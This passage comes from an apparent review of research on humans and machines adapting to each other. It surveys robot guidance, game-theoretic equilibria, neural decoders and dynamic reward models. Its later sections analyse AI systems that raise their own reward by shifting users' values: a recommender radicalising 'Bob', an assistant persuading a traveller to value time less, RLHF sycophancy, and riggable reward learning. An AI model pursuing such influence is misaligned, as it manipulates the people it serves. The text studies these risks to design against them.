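By the last trial, nine of the 16 people with the mutually adapting robot were steering it to the better bottle. These teams performed significantly better than teams whose robot only followed, and significantly worse than teams with the fixed robot, which was guaranteed a perfect score because it ignored the joystick.

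Mutual adaptation therefore improved performance somewhat, without a detectable loss of trust compared with simply following. But with only 16 and 17 people in the two groups, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference in trust. The bottles were also placed symmetrically, and one was better only by stipulation. People who switched had no independent evidence that the robot was right, so the experiment measured their willingness to follow it more than their ability to recognise a better plan.

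This limits what the results mean for value alignment. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues, 2017), an overview of this research, describes a robot that adapts to a person as maximising the person's reward function, and a robot that guides a person as maximising its own. It also describes a model in which people gradually change their reward function to match the robot's, and the robot may fail on purpose to teach them. Teaching people this way is reasonable if they were wrong about which bottle would tip over. If they wanted a different outcome, the same method would reduce disagreement without helping the robot understand them.

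#### Commands and claims of expertise

A robot can also use words to get people to switch plans. In *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues (2017) recruited 151 people online for a simulated task in which each person worked with a robot to carry a table through a door. In the better plan, the robot faced the door so that its sensors could detect the exit.

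When the robot communicated only through its movements, 60% of people switched to its plan. In another group, the robot could also say that it thought it knew the best way, and 79% switched, which was not significantly more. In a third group, it could give an instruction, such as to rotate the table clockwise, and everyone switched. Trust in the robot that gave instructions was statistically equivalent to trust in the silent one, but the study could not establish equivalence for the robot that said it thought it knew the best way.

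Several participants didn't believe the claim, and one said the robot "thinks that he knows better than me". In a follow-up with 52 people, the researchers removed the words "I think", and 90% switched. The increase was again not significant, and some people still thought the robot was wrong. Participants had no way to check the claim, unlike the explanations in the scout game, which described the proposed routes.

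It is a little worrying that a bare instruction worked so well. The participants' own plan was worse by design, so obeying the robot was always the right choice. The experiment did not include a robot that confidently gave bad instructions, which would have shown whether people could tell good instructions from bad ones.

### Do people pick up the machine's tone?

People in conversation often drift towards each other's mood. Fundal, Rambøll and Olsen (2025), in *Alignment, Exploration, and Novelty in Human-AI Interaction*, looked for the same drift in stories that visitors to a Danish science museum wrote with GPT-4o. Each visitor or group took turns with the model, then left the story for the next visitor to continue. Over nine days, visitors produced 27 stories from 3,230 interactions.

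Fundal and colleagues scored how positive or negative each contribution was. The model's tone reliably correlated with the tone of the contribution it was answering, but visitors' tone did not reliably correlate with the tone of what the model had just written. When a second language model replaced the visitors, each model's tone correlated positively with the tone of the contribution it was answering.

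The model therefore followed people's emotional tone more than they followed the model's, at least in this setting. Visitors were writing fiction for fun and had little reason to match the model. Nearly a quarter of the model's contributions were also followed by a new visitor, who had hardly had time to adapt, although the simulation reproduced these changes of visitor. Without a comparison with pairs of people, we cannot tell whether visitors would have matched a human co-author more closely.

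The researchers also report a "rubber-band effect". If the difference in tone between a visitor and the model changed from the early to the middle part of a session, it tended to change back by the end. The slope of this relationship was −0.68 with people and −0.45 in the simulation. But random variation alone should produce a slope of about −0.5, because an unusually high value in the middle raises the first change and lowers the second. The effect is therefore weak evidence that anything was pulling the two sides back.

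### Feeling understood and being understood

In *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction*, Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues (2026) developed a questionnaire to measure whether people feel that a system shares their values. They started with 1,429 items from earlier questionnaires, edited these down to 274 for experts to judge, and tested 106 of them on about 600 people. The final Perceived Value Alignment Scale has 13 items, and responses from about 260 more people confirmed that these fall into two groups. Eight are about whether the system seems to understand the user, for example whether it "can put itself in my shoes". The other five are about whether its actions reflect what the user wants, for example whether it led them away from what they wanted.

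Participants rated systems they had watched or read about. In one pair of scenarios, a travel assistant either correctly planned a cheap trip to London or sent the traveller to London, Ontario, and ignored their budget. In another, a self-driving car turned left either carefully or riskily. Ratings of the systems' actions differed strongly within both pairs, by 0.81 standard deviations for the car, so the scale does respond to obvious failures.

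As Hegemann and colleagues make clear, the scale measures perception, because users can't see a system's internal objectives. In the trip example, users who are asked whether the assistant understands them can only compare their own weight on travel time, v, with the weight they think it is using, y. Call this difference the felt gap. If x is the assistant's actual estimate, the value gap is at most the sum of the felt gap and the picture gap:

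|v − x| ≤ |v − y| + |y − x|

so a small felt gap guarantees a small value gap only if the picture gap is small as well. In the misleading case from the first section, where the user confidently hands over the booking and gets the slow trip, the felt gap is zero.

The questions about actions would probably reveal the mistake once the booking arrived, but by then the user would already have relied on the assistant. People who felt more aligned with a system also trusted it more, with correlations of about 0.6 for both parts of the scale, so it is risky to treat a high score alone as evidence of alignment. A study could check whether users' sense of alignment was justified by also asking them to predict what the system would do, as the scout game did with its sliders.

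### How much should people adjust?

Shen, Knearem and colleagues call for "aligning humans to AI", which covers understanding AI, critiquing it, collaborating with it and adapting to it. There is a good case for the first two, because users can't easily correct a machine if they don't know what it has inferred. In the scout game, the people who saw only proposals did not work out the machine's inferences by themselves.

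But adjusting takes effort, and this approach may shift that effort from developers to users. Learning to calculate regret seems to have tired people, and full explanations made the scout game longer. A developer who finds partial return easier to program may leave thousands of users to adapt to an unnatural way of answering. Where people's natural judgements already fit another model better, it seems fairer to change the machine's assumption first.

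Some methods require less effort from the user. Nikolaidis and colleagues' overview describes cross-training, in which a person and a robot practise a task in a virtual environment and then swap roles, so the robot can learn both what the person does and what the person wants it to do. This improved teamwork and trust, but complex tasks need many rounds, which can be tedious. The researchers then noticed that people tended to use only a few main strategies. A robot that had learned these from earlier users could work out which one a new person preferred without training from scratch.

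Adapting also differs from understanding or critiquing because it can make disagreement disappear without resolving it. In 2026 workshops on co-constructing alignment, users wanted to be able to adjust, limit and refuse what a model did. The adaptability model barely accounts for this kind of refusal. A person who keeps steering towards the other bottle gets a low α whether they are being stubborn, haven't noticed what the robot is doing, or have information about the bottle that the robot lacks. The robot may give way in all three cases, but it learns only that the person is unlikely to adapt, even when they had a good reason for refusing.

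## When both sides adapt, where do they end up?

A user who corrects a machine is reacting to its latest estimate of the user's values, and the machine then adjusts that estimate in response to the correction. Even if both respond sensibly, the estimate may settle on something other than the user's values, or it may never settle.

### How two corrections can overshoot

A small model shows how a pair can fail to settle. It is only an illustration, and it ignores the fact that weights must lie between 0 and 1. In the trip example, the user's weight on travel time is v = 0.8 and the assistant's estimate is x = 0.4. Suppose the user knows the estimate and exaggerates in order to correct it, by stating a weight of

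s = v + k(v − x)

where k is the degree of exaggeration. At k = 0 the user simply states the true weight. The assistant is cautious, because any one statement could be a slip, so it moves only a fraction a of the way towards what it hears:

x ← x + a(s − x)

Since s − x equals (1 + k)(v − x), each round multiplies the error v − x by 1 − a(1 + k). With a = 0.5, the estimate changes as follows.

| Exaggeration (k) | Error multiplied by | Estimate at the start and after three rounds | What happens to the error |
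|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.75 | It halves each round |
| 1 | 0 | 0.4, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | It vanishes at once |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.4, 1.0, 0.7, 0.85 | It changes sign each round and shrinks |
| 4 | −1.5 | 0.4, 1.4, −0.1, 2.15 | It changes sign each round and grows |

The error shrinks only if a(1 + k) is between 0 and 2, so some exaggeration helps when the machine is cautious. Suppose they start with a = 0.5 and k = 0, and both the user and the developer notice how slowly the assistant learns. The user could start exaggerating, with k = 1, or the developer could make the assistant accept each statement in full, with a = 1. Either change alone removes the error in one round. If both happen, the error is multiplied by −1 each round, and the estimate alternates between 0.4 and 1.2 forever.

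Limits on the weights would stop the error from growing indefinitely, but they would not make the estimate settle. With k = 4 and a cap of 1, the estimate ends up alternating between 1 and 0.5.

The user in this model always knows x, but a user with an outdated belief about the assistant's estimate can cause a stable error. Suppose they exaggerate with k = 0.5 and keep believing the estimate is 0.4. They will keep stating 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.0, and the estimate will settle at 1.0.

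When both sides adapt, the process can settle without succeeding. Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden point out in *The Stability of Human/Machine Learning Dynamics* that when a single learner reaches a stable end point, that point is at least locally optimal. This isn't guaranteed when each learner's objective depends on what the other does.

### A game with several resting points

The same three researchers tested where people and adaptive machines end up when their goals differ. Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, describe a game in which a person moves a cursor sideways to choose a number h, while a machine chooses a number m. (Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2025) later published a version in the journal *Scientific Reports*.) The height of a bar on the screen shows the person's cost, and their only instruction is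 to keep the bar as small as possible. They can't see m. The two costs are

c_H = ½h² + (7/30)m² − (1/3)hm + (2/15)h − (22/75)m + 12/125

for the person and

c_M = ½m² + h² − hm

for the machine. The person's cost is zero at h = 0.1 and m = 0.7, and the machine's is zero when both numbers are 0, so no outcome is ideal for both.

Where such a pair can settle depends on what each side assumes about the other. In a Nash equilibrium, each side does the best it can, treating the other's action as fixed. For a fixed m, the person's cost is lowest where its slope in h is zero, which means h − m/3 + 2/15 = 0. For a fixed h, the machine's cost is lowest at m = h. Both conditions hold only at h = m = −0.2.

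In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader knows how the follower will respond and takes that into account. If the person leads, they know that m will end up equal to h. Substituting m = h into the person's cost gives 0.4h² − 0.16h + 0.096, which is lowest at h = 0.2, so h and m are both 0.2.

Each side may also have a conjecture about how the other's action changes in response to its own. If each side chooses its best rule given its conjecture, and both conjectures are correct, the pair are in a consistent conjectural variations equilibrium. In this game, this equilibrium is at about h = 0.276 and m = 0.373.

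In a reverse Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader commits to a rule for responding to the follower, designed so that the follower's best reply is the one the leader prefers. Suppose the machine leads with the rule m = (5/11)h. The two terms of the person's cost that are proportional to h then cancel, leaving approximately 0.096 + 0.40h². This is lowest at h = 0, where the rule sets m to 0, and the machine gets its ideal outcome.

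The published formulas give these costs:

| Equilibrium | h | m | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Stackelberg, person leads | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Consistent conjectures | 0.276 | 0.373 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Reverse Stackelberg, machine leads | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

Moving from the Nash equilibrium to the Stackelberg point would cut the person's cost by 44% without raising the machine's, but neither side can get there by changing its own action while the other's stays fixed. People get stuck this way with each other too. Braun, Ortega and Wolpert (2009), in *Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Motor Interactions*, turned the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by not cooperating although both would do better if they cooperated, into a game of physical movement. Pairs of people mostly ended at the Nash solution, while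 individuals who played both roles, one with each hand, found the cooperative solution.

### Three ways for the machine to adapt

Chasnov and colleagues ran three experiments with this game, each with 20 different people recruited online. The person's task was always the same, and only the machine's way of adapting changed.

#### Following the person

In the first experiment, the machine repeatedly adjusted its action to lower its own cost. With these cost functions, each adjustment moves m a fraction α of the way towards h, which is the assistant's rule in the overshoot model. Each person played 14 trials of 40 seconds, two at each of seven speeds.

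At α = 0 the machine stayed at −0.2, and people's actions did not differ significantly from the Nash equilibrium. At α = 1 the machine copied the person's latest action, and people settled at the Stackelberg point, where their own costs were lower. People could lead without knowing it, because when the machine follows instantly, the bar shows the cost of h when m = h, and anyone who makes the bar as small as possible arrives at 0.2.

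The result at the slow end partly follows from the design, because the researchers fixed the machine at its Nash action and people only had to find the best reply. The change with speed is more informative. Chasnov and colleagues note that if people had also adjusted by gradient descent, with each side following the slope of its own cost while the other's action was held fixed, the machine's speed would not have changed where they ended up. *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (2024) followed up on this effect of speed, and Isa (2024) reproduced the same shift with a simulated person who chose 64 numbers at once and a machine that chose 128.

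#### Modelling the person

In the second experiment, the machine used the rule m = Lh, where m is its action and h is the person's, and tried to learn how people respond. It played trials in pairs, added a constant to its rule in one trial of each pair, and measured how much the person's action changed per unit change in its own. It then used this measurement to choose the slope L that was best for itself.

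The machine starts with L = 1, and a perfectly responding person changes their action by −0.2 for each unit of change in the machine's action. The machine measures this slope and raises L to about 1.17. The person's slope then becomes about −0.35, so the machine raises L to about 1.26. The slope and L approach −0.54 and 1.35, which are the consistent conjectures. Over ten rounds with real people, the slopes shifted significantly in this direction, but the shift in actions was not significant.

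Oddly, this leaves the machine worse off. At the consistent-conjectures point, its cost is about double its starting value, while the person's is a quarter lower. Each update is the machine's best reply to what it has just learned about the person, but it doesn't account for how the person will respond.

#### Adjusting its own rule

In the third experiment, the machine adjusted its slope without modeling the person. It played pairs of trials with slightly different slopes, compared its own cost in the two, and changed the slope in whichever direction lowered that cost. After ten rounds, people's actions had moved from the Stackelberg point towards the machine's ideal outcome, and the machine's cost was not significantly above the lowest possible. The slope had not quite reached the theoretical 5/11.

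People had responded well to every rule they faced. By the end, any movement away from h = 0 made their bar taller. The bar would have had zero height at h = 0.1 and m = 0.7, but the machine's rule did not pass through that point, so people could not find it by moving the cursor.

These people's theoretical cost rose from 0.080 at the Stackelberg point to 0.096, still well below the 0.144 of the Nash equilibrium. A person could in principle gain the advantage by working out how the machine adjusts its rule and responding in a way that misleads it, but Chasnov and colleagues saw no sign of this.

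### From a rival goal to a shared one

The machine in these experiments had its own goal, whereas in an assistance game the person's reward function scores both sides. The third experiment therefore doesn't predict what a correctly designed assistant would do. It is more relevant to an assistant with a wrong estimate of the person's reward function, which also pursues something other than what the person wants, even if nobody intended it to.

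In that case the user's behaviour could be misleading. An observer of the third experiment would see people holding the cursor steadily at 0 and might infer that they want 0, when holding it there is only their best reply to the machine's rule. Suppose a booking assistant answers every complaint about a layover by offering a direct flight at three times the fare. A user who would gladly pay 50% more, but not triple, will sensibly stop complaining. If the assistant takes silence as approval, it will conclude that the user doesn't mind layovers. To avoid this mistake, it has to consider its own rule when it interprets the user's behaviour.

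The game is also far simpler than most uses of an assistant. Each side chose a single number, the researchers told people what to want, and the bar immediately showed the effect of every movement. A traveller may find out only weeks later what a booking was like, and may never learn what the alternatives would have been like. People might be much worse at finding their best reply under those conditions, so their behaviour may not match the theory as closely as it did in the game.

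Isa, Ratliff and Burden (2025), in *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum*, studied the same kind of game with a shared goal. Both sides want to minimise

c = ½h² + ½m²

but only the person sees this cost, as the size of a circle. The machine has to find the best m, which is 0, by watching h.

In the simplest version, the machine first holds its action at its current guess while the person finds their best h. Then it moves its action one for one with the person's, and its final action becomes the new guess. Suppose the machine's guess is 0.4. If the person stays at h = 0, the machine stays at 0.4. Moving to h = −0.2 lowers the machine's action to 0.2, which is the best compromise because the person loses a little on their own action and gains more on the machine's. The machine's error therefore halves each round, so the person is in effect teaching the machine while trying only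 to shrink the circle.

Isa and colleagues tested this version with 80 people, starting the machine from eight different guesses. They tested another 60 people on versions in which one or both sides chose two numbers. In every version, the machine's guess converged consistently towards the person's optimum over ten rounds. The cost function was easy because the person's best action doesn't depend on the machine's, but they report that pilot experiments with the costs from the earlier study also converged. They screened out people who repeatedly failed attention checks.

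People had much the same task in both studies, to make a shape on a screen as small as possible. The machine's objective and update method determined whether people ended up at their own optimum or the machine's.

### Interfaces that read muscles and brains

Some of the most practical research on co-adaptation concerns devices that people control with electrical signals from their muscles or brain. An algorithm called a decoder turns the signals into movements of, for example, a cursor. The user learns which signals produce which movements, while the decoder learns what the user's signals mean.

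Madduri modelled this as a game in *Modeling and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces* (2024) and tested the model with 14 people who steered a cursor after a moving target by tensing their forearm muscles. In the model, the user and the decoder each try to reduce the tracking error plus a penalty for their own effort. In a simplified case, each adjustment multiplies the user's distance from a resting point by 1 − 2α, where α is the user's learning rate. The same formula applies to the decoder, with its own learning rate. These distances shrink only if both rates are between 0 and 1, for the same reason that corrections in the overshoot model must not be too large.

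Madduri didn't know how fast the participants would learn, so she compared a slow decoder with a fast one. Their tracking was worse with the fast decoder throughout the five-minute trials and improved less. The estimated relationship between what participants saw and how they tensed their muscles also changed less, which suggests that the fast decoder was changing too quickly for people to learn to use it.

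In the first bar experiment, by contrast, a faster machine was better for the person. The results probably differ because the fastest machine there followed a constant rule, m = h, so people could learn what their movements would do. A decoder that changes quickly gives the same muscle contraction a different effect from one moment to the next. This suggests that an assistant can respond quickly to requests as long as the way it interprets them stays fairly stable. However, Madduri notes that many of the best decoders for brain implants adapt rapidly, perhaps because their users have had more practice than her participants.

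She also varied the penalty on the decoder's effort, which is roughly how strongly it amplifies the muscle signals. When the penalty was high, the decoder amplified less and users tensed their muscles more, as the model had predicted. Tracking performance did not change significantly, so a developer who measured only performance would have missed the users' extra work. When the decoder amplified more, some users relaxed and kept the cursor at a similar speed, while others kept up their effort and let the cursor go faster.

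A paper based on this research appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026. Sam Burden, one of the senior researchers, suggests using such effects in rehabilitation to prompt muscle activity that would be hard to ask for in words (Gillam, 2026, *UW research team applies game theory to create a new framework*).

Other interfaces adapt successfully too. *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance* describes a robot that assists wrist movements while estimating the person's cost function. In a test with 20 people, the estimates for a representative participant stabilised after about 20 seconds. The review *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* describes a decoder that updated itself using the brain signals people produce when they notice an error. Its accuracy rose by about 20% over six hours with ten participants.

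#### Who adapted to whom?

When such a pair improves, it is hard to tell which side changed. Madduri estimated each user's behaviour by fitting a linear formula to the cursor's movements and the muscle signals. Waggoner (2026), in *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces*, objects that this fit describes the whole system, because the decoder affects which situations the user has to respond to. He proves that two users who behave differently can produce exactly the same fit.

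The proof is less damaging to Madduri's conclusions than it sounds, because it constructs a user whose behaviour varies but looks constant when averaged. A constant user who appears to change is a greater danger, and that can happen if the user's behaviour isn't linear. Suppose someone's muscle effort equals the cursor's error up to an error of 1, then stays at 1 for larger errors. The fitted slope is 1 if all the errors are below 1, but only 0.5 if they all equal 2. A decoder that made tracking worse would then seem to have changed the user's strategy.

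The overshoot model has the same problem. With k = 1 and a = 0.25, a user whose true weight on time is 0.8 throughout will state weights of 1.2, 1.0 and 0.9 in the first three rounds, because the assistant's estimate gets closer to 0.8 and needs less correction. A developer who saw only these statements would think the user was becoming thriftier. For interfaces, Waggoner mainly suggests adding small random changes to the decoder to show how the user responds to the machine itself. A developer could likewise vary the assistant's estimate slightly and check whether the user's statements change in response.

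### More than one stable convention

Madduri's simplified model has two useful resting points. At one, tensing a muscle in a certain way moves the cursor right. At the other, both the user's behaviour and the decoder's interpretation are reversed, so the cursor moves the same way. Similarly, either colour code worked in Fisac and colleagues' example of the red and blue buttons.

The decoder's starting point might therefore determine which convention a pair adopts. In the experiment, the starting point had no detectable effect on performance and only a subtle effect on the final combinations of user and decoder. Madduri suggests that people bring their own preferences for how to move, which would explain why they did not simply reverse their behaviour to match the decoder.

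The overshoot model has many conventions, since any pair with a(1 + k) = 1 removes the error in one round. For example, an assistant that moves its estimate all the way to the stated weight suits a user who states the true weight, while one that moves halfway suits a user who exaggerates with k = 1. If an update replaces the second assistant with the first, a user who has learned to exaggerate this way will get an estimate that never settles, although the new assistant would work perfectly for someone who had never used the old one.

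One convention can also be better than another even when both sides want the same thing. Suppose the user can write a note about what they want from a trip, and the assistant can wait for a note before booking. In made-up numbers, a booking based on a note is worth 1 and one without is worth 0.5. Writing the note subtracts 0.1 for effort, and waiting subtracts 0.05 for delay. Both sides are scored by the same total.

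| | Assistant waits | Assistant books at once |
|---|---|---|
| User writes a note | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| User writes nothing | 0.45 | 0.50 |

When the user writes a note and the assistant waits for it, they are at a Nash equilibrium worth 0.85. When the user writes nothing and the assistant books at once, they are also at a Nash equilibrium, but one worth only 0.50. Neither side can improve on it alone, because a note helps only if the user writes it and the assistant waits for it. Isa and colleagues' game avoided this problem because its cost function had a single minimum that either side could approach without the other.

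Learning from the user's past behaviour does not necessarily help the pair escape. For a single booking, waiting is worthwhile only if the assistant puts the chance of a note above 10%. After dozens of bookings without one, its estimate may well fall below that, and it will stop waiting even if the user would have been willing to write. An assistant that plans further ahead could keep waiting for a while and tell the user that it will read what they write. Ten unanswered waits would lose the pair 0.5 in total, and two bookings under the better convention would more than make up for that.

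## What should the machine aim at if the user's values change?

The overshoot model kept the user's true weight on travel time fixed. Suppose instead that it drifts as the user gets used to what the assistant books. The user's weight starts at v = 0.8 and the assistant's estimate at x = 0.4. Each round, the estimate moves 0.3 of the way to the user's weight, and the user's weight moves 0.1 of the way to the estimate. After one round, v = 0.76 and x = 0.52. After three, they are about 0.72 and 0.64, and both eventually settle at 0.7.

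In general, let a be the fraction the machine moves and b the fraction the user moves. In each round b·x rises by ab(v − x) and a·v falls by the same amount, so the total a·v + b·x never changes. Once the two agree on a weight w, that total equals (a + b)w, which gives

w = (a·v + b·x) / (a + b)

where v and x are the starting values. Each round multiplies the gap by 1 − a − b, so the pair will reach agreement if a + b is between 0 and 2.

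The value gap ends at zero in every case, so perfect agreement doesn't show that the assistant learned what the user first wanted. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.3, the user and the assistant would agree at 0.5, where the user no longer minds which of the two flights they take. With a = 0, the assistant would learn nothing, and they would agree at 0.4.

A developer who had recorded the original 0.8 could tell these cases apart, but would still have to decide whether the assistant should aim at 0.8 or at the weight the user has now. Many researchers avoid this decision by assuming that values stay fixed. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on value alignment for *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* and judged that 53% of them treat values as static. The figure is rough, because annotators agreed on this question only 51% of the time.

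### Reward functions that move

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the Markov decision process, the standard model of decisions over time, so that the machine's actions can change the person's values. Their dynamic reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP, has these parts:

- a set S of states of the world;
- a set A of actions for the machine;
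- a set Θ of cognitive states that the person can be in;
- a rule T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) giving the probability of the next state of the world and the person's next cognitive state;
- a reward function R_θ(s, a, s′) for each θ in Θ.

In the assistance game, θ was a fixed fact about the person. Here it can change at every step and covers anything that affects how the person judges outcomes, including beliefs and moods. Carroll and colleagues define it this broadly because methods for learning reward functions pick up all these influences and cannot reliably separate them.

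Any θ can be used to score any step, including steps at which the person was in a different state. People judge their own lives this way too. For example, someone may object while sober to something they would happily agree to after four drinks.

A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no policy is optimal according to every θ the person could reach. Carroll and colleagues' main example is Bob, whose AI system can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. In each state, Bob scores the system's actions as follows.

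| | System shows conspiracy theories | System does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | −100 | +10 |
| Conspiracy-theorist Bob | +100 | −100 |

Natural Bob wants the system to never show him such material, even if he were to become a conspiracy theorist. The other Bob wants the system to always show it to him, so no policy can be best for both.

### Why satisfaction at each moment rewards influence

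It seems reasonable to score each step by the values the person holds then, since they are the one living through it. Carroll and colleagues call this real-time reward, and argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time come close to optimising it.

Over H steps, always showing Bob conspiracy theories earns −100 on the first step and +100 on each of the remaining H − 1 steps, for a total of 100H − 200. Doing nothing earns 10H. With two steps, the totals are 0 and 20, so the system leaves Bob alone. With three steps, they are 100 and 30, so the system turns him into a conspiracy theorist, even though he starts out strongly opposed.

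Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases where the world is predictable and the person's values can change only once. If the long-run average reward after the change can be higher than the best available without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will bring the change about. Any one-off loss of reward from changing the person matters less as the plan gets longer.

The booking assistant could face the same incentive. Suppose the traveller regularly flies a route with no direct flight. With v = 0.8, the connection is worth 0.42 to them. If v fell to 0.4, the same flight would be worth 0.66. The assistant could therefore gain 0.24 per trip by persuading the traveller to be thriftier, without finding a better flight. Even if the persuasion annoyed them enough to lose the assistant a full point, its total gain would exceed that loss by the fifth trip.

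A defender of real-time reward could say that if Bob really hates the idea, his score should be lower than −100. Carroll and colleagues reply that natural Bob could make his score negative enough to outweigh any number of happy later steps, but conspiracy-theorist Bob could then raise his own scores in response, and this could go on without end. Adding the scores also assumes that a point means the same to both Bobs, which philosophers and economists dispute.

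### How the original values can become a trap

A designer might score every step by the values the person had at the start. If Bob starts in his natural state, the system does nothing, which seems right. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the developers learn his reward function, every conspiracy theory scores +100 and every step without one scores -100, so the system keeps showing him theories. If Bob returned to his natural state and wanted it to stop, the system would still count the next theory as +100 and push him back into being a conspiracy theorist.

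Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They see a risk of it in one-shot preference learning, because the reward function is frozen once it has been learned. In another of their examples, developers build a therapy chatbot around the initial preferences of a user who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot may go on encouraging those patterns when he would otherwise have come to question them. Relearning the reward function every few months wouldn't necessarily help, because a person the system has kept in one state may ask to stay there.

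Optimising the original values doesn't reliably preserve them either. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet. His assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate the life, valuing it at −10 per step. By his original values, the best policy is to make him a poet and keep encouraging him, even though this replaces his ambition with aversion. Carroll and colleagues point out that this policy would still be best by those values however miserable he became.

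### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of alignment, including real-time and initial reward. Seven of them maximise an expected total of scores R_θ, but differ in which θ is used for scoring, how many steps count, or which policies count. The table shows how each notion would affect Derek, and Bob if he starts in his natural state.

| Notion | Whose values score each step | Bob | Derek |
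|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person holds at that step | Influences him | Leaves him alone |
| Final reward | Those the person holds at the end | Influences him | Influences him until the last step |
| Initial reward | Those the person held at the start | Leaves him alone | Influences him |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would probably have held by then without the system | Leaves him alone | Influences him |
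| Constrained real-time reward | Those held at that step, but only policies that don't alter the course of the person's values count | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic reward | Those held now, counting only the next step | Leaves him alone | Influences him |
| Privileged reward | One set of values that the designers consider correct | Depends on their choice | Depends on their choice |
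| ParetoUD | All reachable values, each of which must do at least as well as under inaction | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

Final reward has some appeal because people often judge better in hindsight, but it lets the system change the person who will judge it. With a single step, if the system shows Bob a conspiracy theory, he becomes someone who scores that action +100. If it does nothing, he scores that choice +10. The system therefore influences him at once, whereas under real-time reward it would need three steps. Carroll and colleagues see a resemblance to RLHF, because raters judge an answer after reading it. A model can then score higher by persuading them, for instance through sycophancy, telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

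Natural shifts reward avoids lock-in by letting the standard change as the person's values would have changed without the system. It doesn't encourage the system to help them improve beyond that, and it still leads the system to make Derek a poet, because his ambition is part of his natural state. Constrained real-time reward rules out influence altogether, which leaves the system little to do. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, inaction is its only optimal policy. A tutor under this rule could not make a pupil care about mathematics.

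Privileged reward works well if the designers pick the right values, but picking them is the problem the other notions were meant to solve. Even a good choice can lead the system to push the person away from the chosen values, as happens to Derek if the designers privilege his ambition.

ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. It requires a policy to be unambiguously desirable, meaning that for every θ the person could reach,

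EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction)

where EU_θ(π) is the expected total reward of policy π as scored by θ throughout. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that cannot be improved for any θ without making things worse for another. A booking assistant could tell a traveller about a flight that is both faster and cheaper than their usual one, since every weight between 0 and 1 favours it. But it could do nothing for Bob or Derek, because any other policy is worse than inaction for at least one of their selves. Where no action passes the test, Carroll and colleagues suggest asking whether anyone should build the system at all.

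Designers must still choose a notion of alignment if they treat the person's values as part of the state of the world and use one reward function that depends on them. Carroll and colleagues prove that an ordinary Markov decision process can express whichever notion the designers choose. Their analysis assumes that the system knows every possible θ and how each action changes it, and it includes no experiments with people. The assumption of full knowledge makes the negative result more convincing, because the person's different selves would still disagree even if the system knew exactly what each one wanted.

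### How far ahead should the machine plan?

The three-step threshold in Bob's case suggests keeping plans short. Some influence takes many steps, and a system that cannot plan that far ahead will not find it. When influence has drawbacks at first, short plans also leave less time for later gains to outweigh them.

But a system that plans only a short way ahead can miss the damage its influence does later. In Carroll and colleagues' clickbait example, a misleading headline gets a click now but leaves the user disillusioned with later recommendations. A recommender that considers only the next click always chooses clickbait, while one that plans further ahead can learn to avoid it. Carroll and colleagues say this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer planning horizons.

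Influencing a person's values can be worthwhile only for plans of middling length. In one constructed example, leaving the person alone gives a reward of 1 per step. Influencing them gives −10 in each of the first two steps and then 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by 1 each step. A system that plans one step ahead cannot change the person's values. A system that plans two to five steps ahead can, but it gets less total reward than if it had left the person alone. Influence gives more total reward for plans of 6 to 15 steps, but less again from 16 steps onward.

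Adjusting the horizon to remove one kind of influence may therefore introduce another. For example, lengthening it to discourage clickbait could let the system find ways to addict users. Developers have to choose a horizon that suits the kinds of influence their product makes possible, since no single setting removes them all.

### When the machine can rig what it learns

An assistant that learns while it acts may also be able to make its task easier by steering what it learns. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) analysed this problem in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*. They describe a learning process as a rule that gives the probability P(R | h) of each reward function R after each possible history h of actions and observations.

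The process is riggable if the machine's choice of policy changes the reward function it should expect to learn, averaged over what might happen. It is unriggable if that average is the same for every policy. A stricter condition is that the process be uninfluenceable, so that the reward function depends only on what the world is like:

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

Here μ is a possible world, and the sum runs over all of them. The machine's actions can reveal which world it is in, but they cannot change which reward function is correct in that world.

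In Armstrong and colleagues' example, a child chooses between becoming a banker and becoming a doctor by asking one parent, whose answer is final. Success as a banker earns a reward of 10, and success as a doctor earns 1. How the process behaves depends on what the parents would say.

| What the parents would say | Type of process | Effect of choosing whom to ask |
|---|---|---|
| They always agree, and either career is equally likely | Uninfluenceable | None, because each parent reveals the same fact |
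| Each answer is equally likely, regardless of the other parent's | Unriggable but influenceable | None on average, but it decides the career when they disagree |
| The mother says banker and the father says doctor | Riggable | It decides the career |

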